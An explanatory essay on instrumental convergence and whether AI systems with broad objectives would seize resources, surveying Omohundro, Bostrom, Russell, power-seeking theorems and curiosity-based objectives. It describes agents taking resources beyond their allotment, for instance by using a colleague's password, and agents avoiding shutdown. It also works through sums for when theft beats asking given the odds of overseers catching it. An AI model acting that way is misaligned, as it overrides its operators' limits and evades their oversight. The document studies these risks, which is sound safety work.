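# Would an AI that optimises a broad objective acquire resources? The role of training and loss design

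## The question and its basic terms

In AI safety, resource acquisition means an AI system gaining control of computers, money, equipment, access or labour beyond what its operators allotted. A system told to make scientific discoveries could do more with extra processors, robots and laboratories. Since at least the 2000s, researchers have argued over whether such a system would try to get these resources without being told to. The answer depends on the system's aim, its training and what it can reach.

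Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has illustrated the worry with a medical example. As Koch reports it in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, a machine asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible might give everybody tumours so that it could run all its trials at once. In the NZ Herald's version, the machine gets through the medical literature and forms its hypotheses quickly, so testing is the slow part.

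In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back a cure more than any shortage of intelligence. If she is right, extra computers would help an AI trying to cure cancer less than technology companies suppose. But Russell's machine is short of data, and it uses human bodies as the resource to get it, since causing tumours in many people is a monstrous but fast way of collecting data. Her argument changes which resource would be worth taking, but the machine would still have the same reason to take it.

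In an older example, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a program set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might turn the Earth into supercomputers to search through proofs more efficiently. *Why We Need Friendly AI*, by Muehlhauser and Bostrom, uses the same conjecture as its example of a goal that would lead a superintelligent machine to seize the resources people need to live.

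Neither story involves a malicious order. In Aventine's interview *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell compares such orders to asking a taxi driver to go to the airport. The passenger does not tell the driver to avoid hitting pedestrians, because both take that for granted. A machine that optimises only for reaching the stated destination lacks this shared background. A present-day language model can state that passengers do not want pedestrians killed, but its training may or may not make it act accordingly.

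### Objectives, scores and agents

An *objective* is a standard that ranks outcomes as better or worse. People state objectives in words, but training requires a number, so developers define a numerical score. The score is called a *loss* if training adjusts the system to lower it, and a *reward* if training adjusts the system to raise it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes the "standard model" of AI as a division of labour in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest.

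Russell defines an *agent* as anything that perceives and acts, which includes thermostats and corporations. The question of resource acquisition concerns a narrower class of agents, systems that choose actions over several steps and receive the results as they go. Suppose a developer trains an agent to find antibiotics. In each bounded run, or *episode*, the agent may order up to 200 laboratory tests, seeing each result before it orders the next, and then submits ten compounds. The reward might be the number of submitted compounds that kill bacteria in a final check. The agent's *policy* is the rule, learned in training, that determines its next action from what it has seen so far. Over many episodes, the training algorithm shifts the policy towards choices that tended to precede high reward.

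Where rewards arrive at several steps, training usually raises the expected value of a weighted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. A reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one when γ is 0.99, and for almost nothing when γ is 0.9. The *horizon* is how far ahead consequences still count towards the score. The end of the episode is a harder limit, because whatever happens after the last step adds nothing to the sum.

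None of this guarantees that the trained agent pursues the score. In another interview, 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell points out that two popular kinds of reinforcement-learning agent contain no representation of the objective, although the reward shapes them during training. He still calls the result an optimiser of that reward, which is a stronger claim than the mechanism supports. A policy that scored well in training can competently pursue something else under new conditions, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. Fourie (2025) lists it in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* among the standard explanations of how unwanted goals arise.

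Most of the argument depends on the idea of an *instrumental goal*, which is something an agent seeks because it helps to reach another goal. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) contrast instrumental goals with end goals. Their case for resource acquisition is that an agent with more resources will be better at achieving its end goals, whatever they are.

### The claim about almost any goal

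Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, gave the first well-known statement of the idea in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that giving a system harmless goals is not enough to make it harmless, and that advanced systems will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. His argument assumes only that a system compares the expected consequences of its possible actions and takes the action most likely to meet its goals. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

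*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), on Omohundro's website, describes a robot whose sole goal is to play good chess. The robot needs processors to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors, so it develops the subgoals of getting both. It does better to get them early, since it can then use them for longer and keep others from getting them. Omohundro then moves directly to the robot breaking into computers and robbing banks, which is the weakest step in the argument. A chess robot could also win prize money or ask its owner for a faster machine, and it would rob a bank only if robbery looked like the better option and nothing in its goal counted against it.

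The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the claim more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observed that most people have an instrumental reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

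Resources are on Bostrom's list because matter, energy and computing can be turned to nearly any purpose once technology is good enough. Even an agent that cared only about what happens inside one small region of space could use resources from outside it to build defences for the region and computers to work out better uses of it. Bostrom also says that an agent may do better to leave resources alone if it can't easily gather them or convert them into something useful, or if its rivals already hold them. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions another exception, a system whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

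The argument for unlimited resource acquisition concerns a superintelligence with no serious opposition. Present-day systems look more like Bostrom's exceptions, since computing costs money, owners guard it and other users compete for it. But the operator pays for the computing, so unless developers include the price in the agent's score, using an extra thousand processors may not lower that score.

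Omohundro and Bostrom argued for the claim in prose. Mathematicians have since proved versions of it under stated assumptions, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has examined it using decision theory.

### Three ways for an objective to be broad

The objective "make scientific discoveries" is broad in three ways that people tend to conflate. It spans many fields, it has no finishing point because more success always adds something, and it covers a long time because a discovery's value may become clear only decades later.

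An objective can be broad, open-ended or long-term without being the other two. An exam with one question from each of forty subjects is broad, but the candidate can finish it in an afternoon, and a perfect mark leaves nothing to gain. Printing as many decimals of pi as possible before noon is open-ended because more decimals are always better, but the task is narrow and ends within hours. Sending back a single photograph from a space probe after a forty-year flight is a narrow task with a definite end, but the probe's makers have to plan decades ahead.

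The separation matters because the incentive to acquire resources does not need all three. Calculating decimals of pi is about as narrow as a goal can be, yet Bostrom uses it as an example of a goal that would, in many situations, give an agent reason to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources. The incentive arises because the task has no finishing point and the agent has enough time for the benefit of new machines to outweigh the effort of getting them. A spread of fields widens the range of resources that would be useful, and training across many fields may teach a system more of the skills it would need to obtain them.

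Giving a goal a finishing point does not fully prevent an agent from acquiring resources either. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could still use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, then check again. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure of its count and each round of checks halves the remaining doubt. The first round adds half a percentage point to its expected success, the second a quarter of a point, and the third an eighth. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if checking carries no penalty, the agent has no reason to stop. If each round carries a penalty equivalent to a tenth of a point, it stops after the third. The bounded goal therefore becomes safe in this respect only when acquiring resources carries some penalty, though a small one is enough.

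### Using, asking and taking

Only some of the ways an agent uses resources are a problem. In the earlier example, the developers gave the antibiotic agent 200 tests. It may use all 200, as they intended. It may tell its supervisor that 500 more tests would probably turn up another candidate. Or it may find a colleague's password in a shared folder and use it to order the 500 tests on another group's account.

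Of heavy use of an allotment, requests for more resources and unauthorised acquisition, only the last is a safety failure in itself. Acquisition is unauthorised when nobody with the right to approve it has done so, even if the extra tests lead to a good drug. Heavy use can be wasteful, and a request can be dishonest. If an agent invents results to win a larger budget, the approval it obtains means little. But an overseer who sees the request can refuse it.

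The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom give an agent a reason to have more resources, but they don't establish which of these it would choose, because a granted request would serve as well as theft. Taking scores better for the agent when asking is slow or likely to fail, the agent expects to get away with taking, and the score includes no penalty for it. AI agents have already taken the third route in incidents from 2024 onwards.

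### Four links

Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire physical and computational resources as a precaution. That sentence packs several conditions together. Unauthorised acquisition in pursuit of a broad objective requires all of the following:

1. More resources raise the score.
2. Training produces a system that pursues the score.
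3. The system can act on the world, directly or through people.
4. Nothing in the loss, or in the scope of training, offsets the gain.

Breaking any one of these links would stop the behaviour. The first fails if more resources would not help, as when a proof check already runs in a second on a laptop and a data centre would add nothing. The second fails if training has produced something that only resembles a score-seeker. A model trained to imitate research papers may write that more computing time would be welcome, because scientists write such things, without aiming to obtain it. The third fails for a program that prints a list of compounds and cannot place an order, provided that its readers do not simply carry out whatever it prints. The fourth fails if developers subtract more from the agent's score for each hour of machine time than the hour adds, or train it on so narrow a set of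 tasks that it never learns how anyone obtains a server.

This does not rule out every theft by an AI system. A criminal could instruct a system to steal, or a system could learn a different goal in training that also requires money. The four links describe only one route to theft, in which a system steals in pursuit of a respectable aim.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used the same method on a larger question. He split the case for an AI catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The systems he worries about make and carry out plans on the basis of models of the world, and those models represent fairly accurately what gaining power would achieve. In the four-link chain these properties belong partly to the second link and partly to the third. The arithmetic carries over as well:

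P(all four) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where each p is the probability of a link given the links before it. At 0.8 apiece the product is about 0.41, and a zero anywhere makes it zero. Real measures seldom get a link down to zero. They also affect one another, since the training that makes an agent better at running experiments may make it better at getting hold of equipment.

Fourie doubts that developers can remove instrumental goals by technical means and thinks they should manage these goals instead. He argues that when people impose an end on a system, and the system pursues it over a long period in a particular environment, certain enabling conditions become necessary. That necessity depends on the circumstances, and a designer can shorten the period or change the environment, though this makes the system less useful. Everitt and colleagues report a more radical proposal from the engineer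 Eric Drexler, who argued that increasingly automated research could reach superhuman ability through specialised tools, without a goal-driven planner. They contrast this with Bostrom's worry that competing organisations may build the planner anyway, because an AI can help people more when they hand it more tasks.

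## How more compute and laboratories raise a discovery score

A research system does no research while it looks for extra machines, so the machines raise its score only if they add more work than it loses during the search. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how the net effect on the score depends on the time available, the size of the gain and the risk of getting caught.

### Working or acquiring

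Suppose a system makes r discoveries a week and has T weeks. If it works throughout, it makes rT discoveries. Alternatively, it can spend the first k weeks obtaining machines and then work at m times its old rate for the remaining T − k weeks. Acquiring pays if

m(T − k) > T, or equivalently T > mk/(m − 1).

The rate r cancels out, so the choice doesn't depend on how quickly the system makes discoveries without the machines. If the machines double the rate (m = 2) and take ten weeks to get (k = 10), acquiring them leads to more discoveries only when the system has more than 20 weeks. Over 52 weeks, it makes 84r discoveries if it acquires the machines and 52r if it works throughout. Over 15 weeks, it makes 10r if it acquires them and 15r if it doesn't.

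Doubling compute may not double the number of discoveries. If it multiplies output by only 2^0.3, or about 1.23, the threshold rises to about 53 weeks, so a system with a year to run would do very slightly better to keep working than to acquire more compute.

Now suppose that the system can go on doubling its rate, and that each doubling takes another ten weeks:

| Doublings | Weeks acquiring | Weeks of research | Discoveries |
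|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 52 | 52r |
| 1 | 10 | 42 | 84r |
| 2 | 20 | 32 | 128r |
| 3 | 30 | 22 | 176r |
| 4 | 40 | 12 | 192r |
| 5 | 50 | 2 | 64r |

The best plan is to spend 40 of the 52 weeks acquiring machines. This result favours the system by assuming that every doubling takes the same time, although the fourth requires eight times as many new machines as the first and may well take longer. The assumption is more plausible if the machines already acquired help to get the next ones. With the weaker multiplier of 1.23, even one round of acquisition does not raise the discovery score.

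Suppose there is a probability p that overseers discover the acquisition before the new machines have produced anything, and end all work. With T = 52 and m = 2, a system that acquires the machines expects 84r(1 − p) discoveries. This exceeds the 52r it would expect without them only when p is below about 0.38. More time would raise this threshold, but never above one half if the rate only doubles. A tenfold increase in the rate over the same year would raise the threshold to about 0.88.

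The break-even probability of being caught also depends on the penalty. If the overseers only take the machines back and let the system return to work, it still makes 42r discoveries after being caught, and the break-even probability rises from 0.38 to 0.76. A quick procedure for requesting machines lowers it. If asking takes two weeks, the overseers grant half of all requests, and approved machines arrive at once, then asking is worth 75r on average, and taking the machines beats asking only when p is below about 0.11.

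These sums count a discovery in week 52 the same as one in week 1. Discounting, which a later section covers, makes waiting for machines less attractive. The sums also show only what would raise the score, not what a trained system does.

### What is scarce in each science

The multiplier m depends on which step takes the most time. Suppose, in another invented case, that 90 per cent of the time behind each discovery is spent on experiments and 10 per cent on computing. Doubling the computers then raises output by about 5 per cent, so acquiring them increases the discovery score only if the system has more than 200 weeks. Even unlimited computing would raise output by no more than 11 per cent. Doubling the laboratories raises it by about 82 per cent, which lowers the threshold to 22 weeks.

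Mathematics relies more on computing than on laboratories. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, verifies a result or returns a detailed error within seconds. They are sceptical about autonomous AI in the natural sciences but do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics. Because checking is so fast, most of the work is in finding something worth checking, and more processors allow a system to try more proofs at once. The returns from adding processors can still fall steeply. A blind search with ten options at every step needs ten times the computing for each step it adds to the proof, so a mathematician's sense of where to look may help more than a data centre.

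The same group gives much longer times for materials science. A density functional theory calculation, which estimates a material's properties from quantum mechanics, takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone must then interpret the result before it counts as evidence. AI systems have already generated millions of candidate crystal structures, doing decades of screening in days. More processors would add more candidates, but furnaces, measuring equipment and skilled chemists determine how fast those candidates can be made and tested.

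Bisht and colleagues also identify records of failed experiments as an easily overlooked resource. Journals rarely publish failed syntheses. In a 2016 experiment that they cite, a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. An agent trying to discover materials might therefore gain more from copying another group's laboratory notebooks, which takes only a password, than from using that group's computers.

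Computational biology falls somewhere between mathematics and materials. Programs that predict protein shapes run on ordinary processors, but they learned from structures that experimenters had determined, often by X-ray crystallography. Duraisamy (2025) writes in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that a single crystallography experiment might take months and cost thousands of dollars. He cites no source, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. Extra computing lets a system screen more molecules against existing data, but the system needs new measurements for questions on which nobody has collected data.

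In wet-laboratory work, with living cells and chemicals, running an experiment is often more practical than simulating it, because a close enough simulation can take an enormous amount of computing. Dsouza, in *The Physical World is the Hidden Compute*, describes a cell culture or a reaction vessel as carrying out a computation whose answer the scientist only has to read. He expects research to split into fields where computers can do the testing by themselves, such as algorithm design and theorem proving, and fields where progress is limited by getting the right data, such as biology, medicine and much of chemistry. Dsouza calls his essay fairly speculative and offers no measurements, but the timings from Bisht and colleagues fit his division.

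A second incubator doubles the number of cultures but doesn't make any of them grow faster. If each experiment needs the result of the one before, extra equipment may save almost no time. The 82 per cent gain from doubling the laboratories depends on the assumption that the experiments could run side by side.

Instruments can matter more than reasoning because reasoning cannot extract an answer that the data do not contain. Duraisamy's example is Michael Faraday, who discovered electromagnetic induction by experiment before it could be deduced from Maxwell's equations. The physicist Freeman Dyson counted about twenty scientific revolutions in five centuries that came from new tools, compared with six or seven from new concepts. Duraisamy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which is less convincing, since they concern what a formal system can prove and have no obvious bearing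 on how many proteins a laboratory must crystallise. Instruments are not always the bottleneck, however. Duraisamy notes that in high-energy physics, where detectors already produce enormous amounts of data, the bottleneck is now managing complexity.

How easily a system could take extra resources also depends on which input is scarce. An agent can obtain processor time, passwords and data over a network, perhaps within minutes. To get a furnace or a technician, it has to place orders and deal with people, who may ask questions. In the calculation, physical equipment therefore usually has a larger k and a larger p. Extra resources would be easiest to take in mathematics and other fields limited by computing. Automated laboratories that accept orders from software reduce this difference.

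### Objectives that reward knowledge itself

Somebody has to decide what counts as a discovery before an AI can be scored on it. Several researchers have tried to do without that judge by rewarding an agent for learning. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, described an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. He placed it halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI, two idealised models that no real computer can run in full. Solomonoff induction predicts the future by weighing every computable explanation of the data, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI uses such predictions to choose the actions with the highest expected reward.

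Orseau explained in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that his agent worked only in worlds without chance. In other worlds, it could mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced it with an agent that ignores noise and seeks as much information as possible about its unknown world.

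The new agent has a set of hypotheses about its environment. Each hypothesis ν has a weight w_ν, its probability given everything the agent has seen so far. Averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses by weight gives an overall prediction, ξ. The agent chooses its actions to maximise expected information gain, for which *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives the formula:

E[IG] = Σ_ν w_ν KL(ν ‖ ξ), with KL(ν ‖ ξ) = Σ_e ν(e) log₂(ν(e)/ξ(e))

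Here e ranges over the possible observations, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one hypothesis's prediction is from the average prediction. An experiment is valuable when the hypotheses the agent still considers plausible disagree about its result. On average, the gain equals the fall in the agent's uncertainty, which is how *AIXIjs* (2017) defines the gain.

Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses about a compound: it always kills a certain bacterium, or it never does. One perfect test yields one bit of information, and repeating it yields nothing. Tossing a fair coin also yields nothing, because both hypotheses predict the same odds. An agent that sought entropy, or unpredictability as such, would score a full bit for every toss. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives this distraction by noise as the reason entropy-seeking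 agents do badly in worlds with chance events.

None of these works addresses resource acquisition, but the formula has consequences for it. If the test gives the right answer only 75 per cent of the time, its first use yields about 0.19 bits instead of one. Replacing it with a perfect test therefore raises the agent's immediate score more than fivefold, which gives the agent a direct reason to want the better instrument. Extra processors don't help the ideal agent, because the mathematics assumes it has unlimited computation, but any machine that approximated it would need a great many.

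Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids inescapable traps. It would presumably treat being switched off as one, because that would end all further observation. The agent would then have a reason to protect the equipment it runs on.

The agent can run out of things to learn if its list of hypotheses is short. Identifying the true one among a million equally likely hypotheses takes only about 20 bits of information, and once the agent has those it has no use for another instrument. If the list includes every computable world, there is no apparent point at which the agent would finish learning. Instead of shortening the list, a developer could make small gains not worth pursuing. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes BayesExp, an agent that pursues reward and explores only when the expected information gain exceeds a threshold. A fixed threshold would remove the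 reason to obtain a laboratory just to learn a trivial fact, but the threshold in BayesExp falls towards zero over time.

In the interview with MIRI, Orseau argued that knowledge has an advantage over reward because an agent cannot fake it. An agent that seeks reward might seize control of its reward signal and then lose interest in science, but one that seeks knowledge gains nothing by feeding itself observations it already expects. It therefore has to get its information from the world, with whatever equipment that requires.

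Jürgen Schmidhuber, who developed artificial curiosity in the early 1990s, proposed rewarding an agent for progress in learning. In one version the reward is

L(before) − L(after)

where L is the number of bits needed to store the agent's past observations, using its model of the world before and after an update. Suppose that a table of planetary positions takes 10,000 bits to store, and only 2,000 once the agent has worked out the orbits. The agent receives a reward of 8,000, once. Pure noise brings no lasting reward because no model can compress it.

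Processors are worth more under this objective than under Orseau's, because the agent can use them to find patterns in data it already has. New instruments become attractive once it has found all the patterns in that data. Such an agent might also generate learnable puzzles in a simulation and never need a laboratory. It would then want a lot of computing but discover little about the real world.

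*Empowerment* rewards control over the future. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and later work such as *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) builds on it. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's next n actions can carry into what its sensors register afterwards:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the action sequence A from the present state s, and S′ is the later sensor reading. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent with eight possible outcomes has three bits of empowerment. If a key to the laboratory next door raises that number to 32, the agent has five bits.

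A discovery score rewards equipment only for the discoveries it leads to, whereas empowerment rewards access itself. A key to a laboratory therefore raises an agent's empowerment even if the agent never opens the door. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a similar argument about a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions. They interpret one term in its mathematics as empowerment, and conclude that power-seeking can follow directly from maximising that term as well as from pursuing future reward. Their result concerns an idealised agent and doesn't show that language models maximise empowerment.

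Even empowerment does not reward every resource. Each doubling of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about adds only one bit. A thousand more processors of the same type add nothing unless they let the agent bring about something new within its n steps, and a laboratory adds nothing if the agent cannot control it.

### Would a curious AI spare people?

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity as a safety measure. In a public discussion in July 2023, he said his company xAI would build an artificial general intelligence whose overarching purpose was to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). He argued that a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because people make the universe more interesting. He added that Earth is far more interesting than Mars, and that curiosity is safer than programming in somebody's morality.

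Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies. He argued that an AI that found people interesting might keep half of them miserable as a control group. It would eventually learn enough about human happiness and move on to another subject. It might also learn more efficiently by scanning people and running simulations of them. He predicted that the AI would eventually take the Earth apart for material to build an enormous particle accelerator.

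Alexander worried that a curious AI might replace people with random noise, which is more complex. That would be a danger with an entropy-seeking agent, but the agent of Orseau and colleagues gives noise no value. His point about boredom still holds, because their formula gives no value to repeating an experiment whose result is known. Such an agent would value people only while it was still learning from them, and only if studying them was the best use of its time and equipment.

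Musk gave a fuller version that addresses resources on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He argued that eliminating humanity would gain an AI very few extra robots or solar cells, and that the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that the AI might turn people into something more interesting, and that humans, though curious, are not expanding chimpanzees' territory. Musk answered that humans have set up protected zones for chimpanzees. He also said that he was speaking of probabilities and did not expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

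Musk's argument is strongest for an AI that already has the resources of the solar system, since people would use only a tiny fraction of them. It is weaker for an AI still confined to Earth, where people own the power stations and can switch it off. An AI can also preserve humanity while taking most of what humanity has, much as people keep chimpanzees in reserves. Musk says that understanding the universe requires increasing the scale of intelligence in it, which implies that a curious AI would acquire resources. He and Alexander disagree about how people would fare while it did.

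Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with Alexander. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient use of resources for producing truths. If the AI were optimising only for truths, Musk would need to show that people contribute enough to justify the land and energy they use, not just say that they are more interesting than rocks.

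Alexander, like Yudkowsky and Soares, also doubts that xAI could build the AI that Musk describes. He worries about goal misgeneralisation, since many different goals would produce curious-looking behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after the company instructed it not to shy away from well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims. The episode is good evidence that an instruction can have unintended effects, but much weaker evidence of how a curious superintelligence would treat people, because Grok was a chatbot answering users and nobody had shown that it was maximising knowledge.

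## What the theorems on power-seeking prove

Musk and Alexander disagreed about whether an AI that valued knowledge would leave people alone. Years earlier, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) had mathematically analysed the simpler case of an agent that places no value on what happens to people. Its theorems are about resources, while the better-known theorems of Alexander Turner and his colleagues are about keeping options open. Turner's theorems cover a much wider range of goals but are less specific about what an agent would take.

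### Taking from a region the agent does not value

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the world into regions. At each step the agent shares out its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use resources up or produce new ones. Each region's final state has a value, and the agent picks the plan with the highest total:

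U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

An agent is *indifferent* to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

The first theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to what happens in a region. If the agent can make a net gain of resources there without disturbing its best plan for everywhere else, at least one optimal plan includes doing so. The agent has no reason to leave the resources alone, though it may have no reason to take them either. The second theorem is that if the extra resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every optimal plan takes something from the region.

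Suppose a research agent values only the discoveries in its own laboratory and has enough electricity to make ten. Running a cable to the greenhouse next door uses two units of electricity, but the agent soon recovers them and gains enough for two more discoveries. Every optimal plan therefore takes electricity from the greenhouse. The third theorem covers an agent that also cares a little about the greenhouse. If the difference between the greenhouse's best and worst states is worth one discovery to the agent, it still takes the electricity, because it gains two. If the difference is worth three, and losing power would ruin the plants, the agent does not run the cable.

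The proofs are short, and their conclusions depend mostly on the assumptions. The theorems assume that the agent can acquire resources with little time and risk, which the earlier calculation tried to check. They also assume that the agent knows what each of its actions will do and always finds the best plan. The second theorem proves only that the agent takes some resources, which could be very few.

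Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world called the Bit Universe to show how an agent can use up a region's resources. Each region consists of m bits, and in the simplest case every bit starts as a 0 or a 1. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and leaves the bit permanently disordered, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, and gives some regions more weight than others. If one region has no weight and there are at least m zeros elsewhere, every optimal plan burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If the region has some weight, it ends up with at most one 0, because the agent has burned any other 0s or turned them into 1s.

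Suppose people live in that region and like their bits in the pattern 0101. An indifferent agent burns the pattern for energy, and an agent that values the region may turn it into 1111. To preserve the pattern, the agent has to value the features that the residents care about as well as the region itself.

Even if eliminating humanity would gain an AI very little, as Musk says, a small gain is enough for an indifferent agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same reply to Frank Tipler, who holds that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would ignore people. An agent with plentiful energy in the asteroid belt would still have reason to take the Earth's energy unless doing so used more energy than it yielded, and each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. They also expect such an agent to trade with people only while trade brings in more than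 force would. Musk, however, expects his AI to find people interesting, so it would not be indifferent. By the third theorem, people would be safe from it only if that interest were worth at least as much to it as what it could do with their resources.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, finds the first two theorems plausible but unsurprising. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he compares the indifferent agent to himself, since he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. He adds that designers would presumably set the weight on the region where people live, and could make it large enough that the agent moves resources there from elsewhere. A large weight doesn't help if the measure is wrong, since in the Bit Universe the agent would then only fill the region with 1s. But Thorstad is right that the theorems don't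 show that designers will choose a small weight or a bad measure.

### Power as an average over goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what one can predict about an agent without knowing its goal. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state has a reward, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible discounted sum of rewards.

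They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent could get from s onwards under a reward function R, and E is the average over many reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

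Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If it can choose which of two states to settle in, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three states to choose from it is 3/4, and with n states it is n/(n + 1). The hundredth state adds about 0.0001, so a new option adds much more power to an agent that has few.

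The definition assumes that the agent can find the best policy, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this can give odd results. For example, some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the person has the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer a second version, which counts only what the agent would achieve with the policies it knows how to find. Under that version, a DNA sequencer does not increase the power of an agent that doesn't know how to use it.

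### Counting permutations

An average over goals depends on which goals go into it. If the only goal in the average is to be switched off, being switched off has the greatest possible power. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from any reward function and rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. They call the full set of rearrangements the function's orbit. In their sense, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements support it as oppose it.

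A small example shows how the counting works. An agent can switch itself off, which leads to final state A, or carry on and then settle in B, C or D. The final states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and there are no other rewards. In 6 of the 24 possible orders, A has the highest reward, so the agent does best to switch itself off. In the other 18, B, C or D has the highest reward, so the agent does best to carry on. Carrying on is more often the best choice because it leads to three of the four final states, even though survival itself earns no reward. If it led to 99 final states instead of three, it would be the best choice in 99 per cent of the orders.

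Turner and colleagues prove two main results of this type. The first holds at every discount rate. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open to it after another, and the agent can reach these futures only through those actions. Then the first action is optimal for most reward functions, and it leads to at least as much power as the second for most of them. Exact copies are hard to find outside small examples.

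The second result doesn't need such exact symmetry, but it applies only to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, the case where γ is 1. Such agents tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run outcomes. Designers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so these agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are very different from the game's own score.

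Neither result is about money, processors or laboratories. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies of far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from others.

An optimal policy also does not always seek power. In one of their examples, an agent can take a longer route that leads to three possible final states, which gives it a power of 3/4, or a shorter route that leads to only two of them, which gives it 2/3. With random rewards, the shorter route is better two times in three, because the longer one is better only if the best state is the one the shorter route misses. Similarly, an agent that already has a promising antibiotic on its bench might do worse by leaving to acquire another laboratory.

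### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three easily confused claims: that power would help agents with many different goals achieve them, that intelligent agents are likely to pursue power, and that they are likely to pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for an AI catastrophe needs the third claim, which is the strongest. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

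Much of his case is against the strongest claim, which doesn't have to be true for an AI to acquire resources. An agent that steals 500 laboratory tests, for example, disempowers nobody. The bank example still applies, though, because an agent may have a use for the tests and also care about not stealing.

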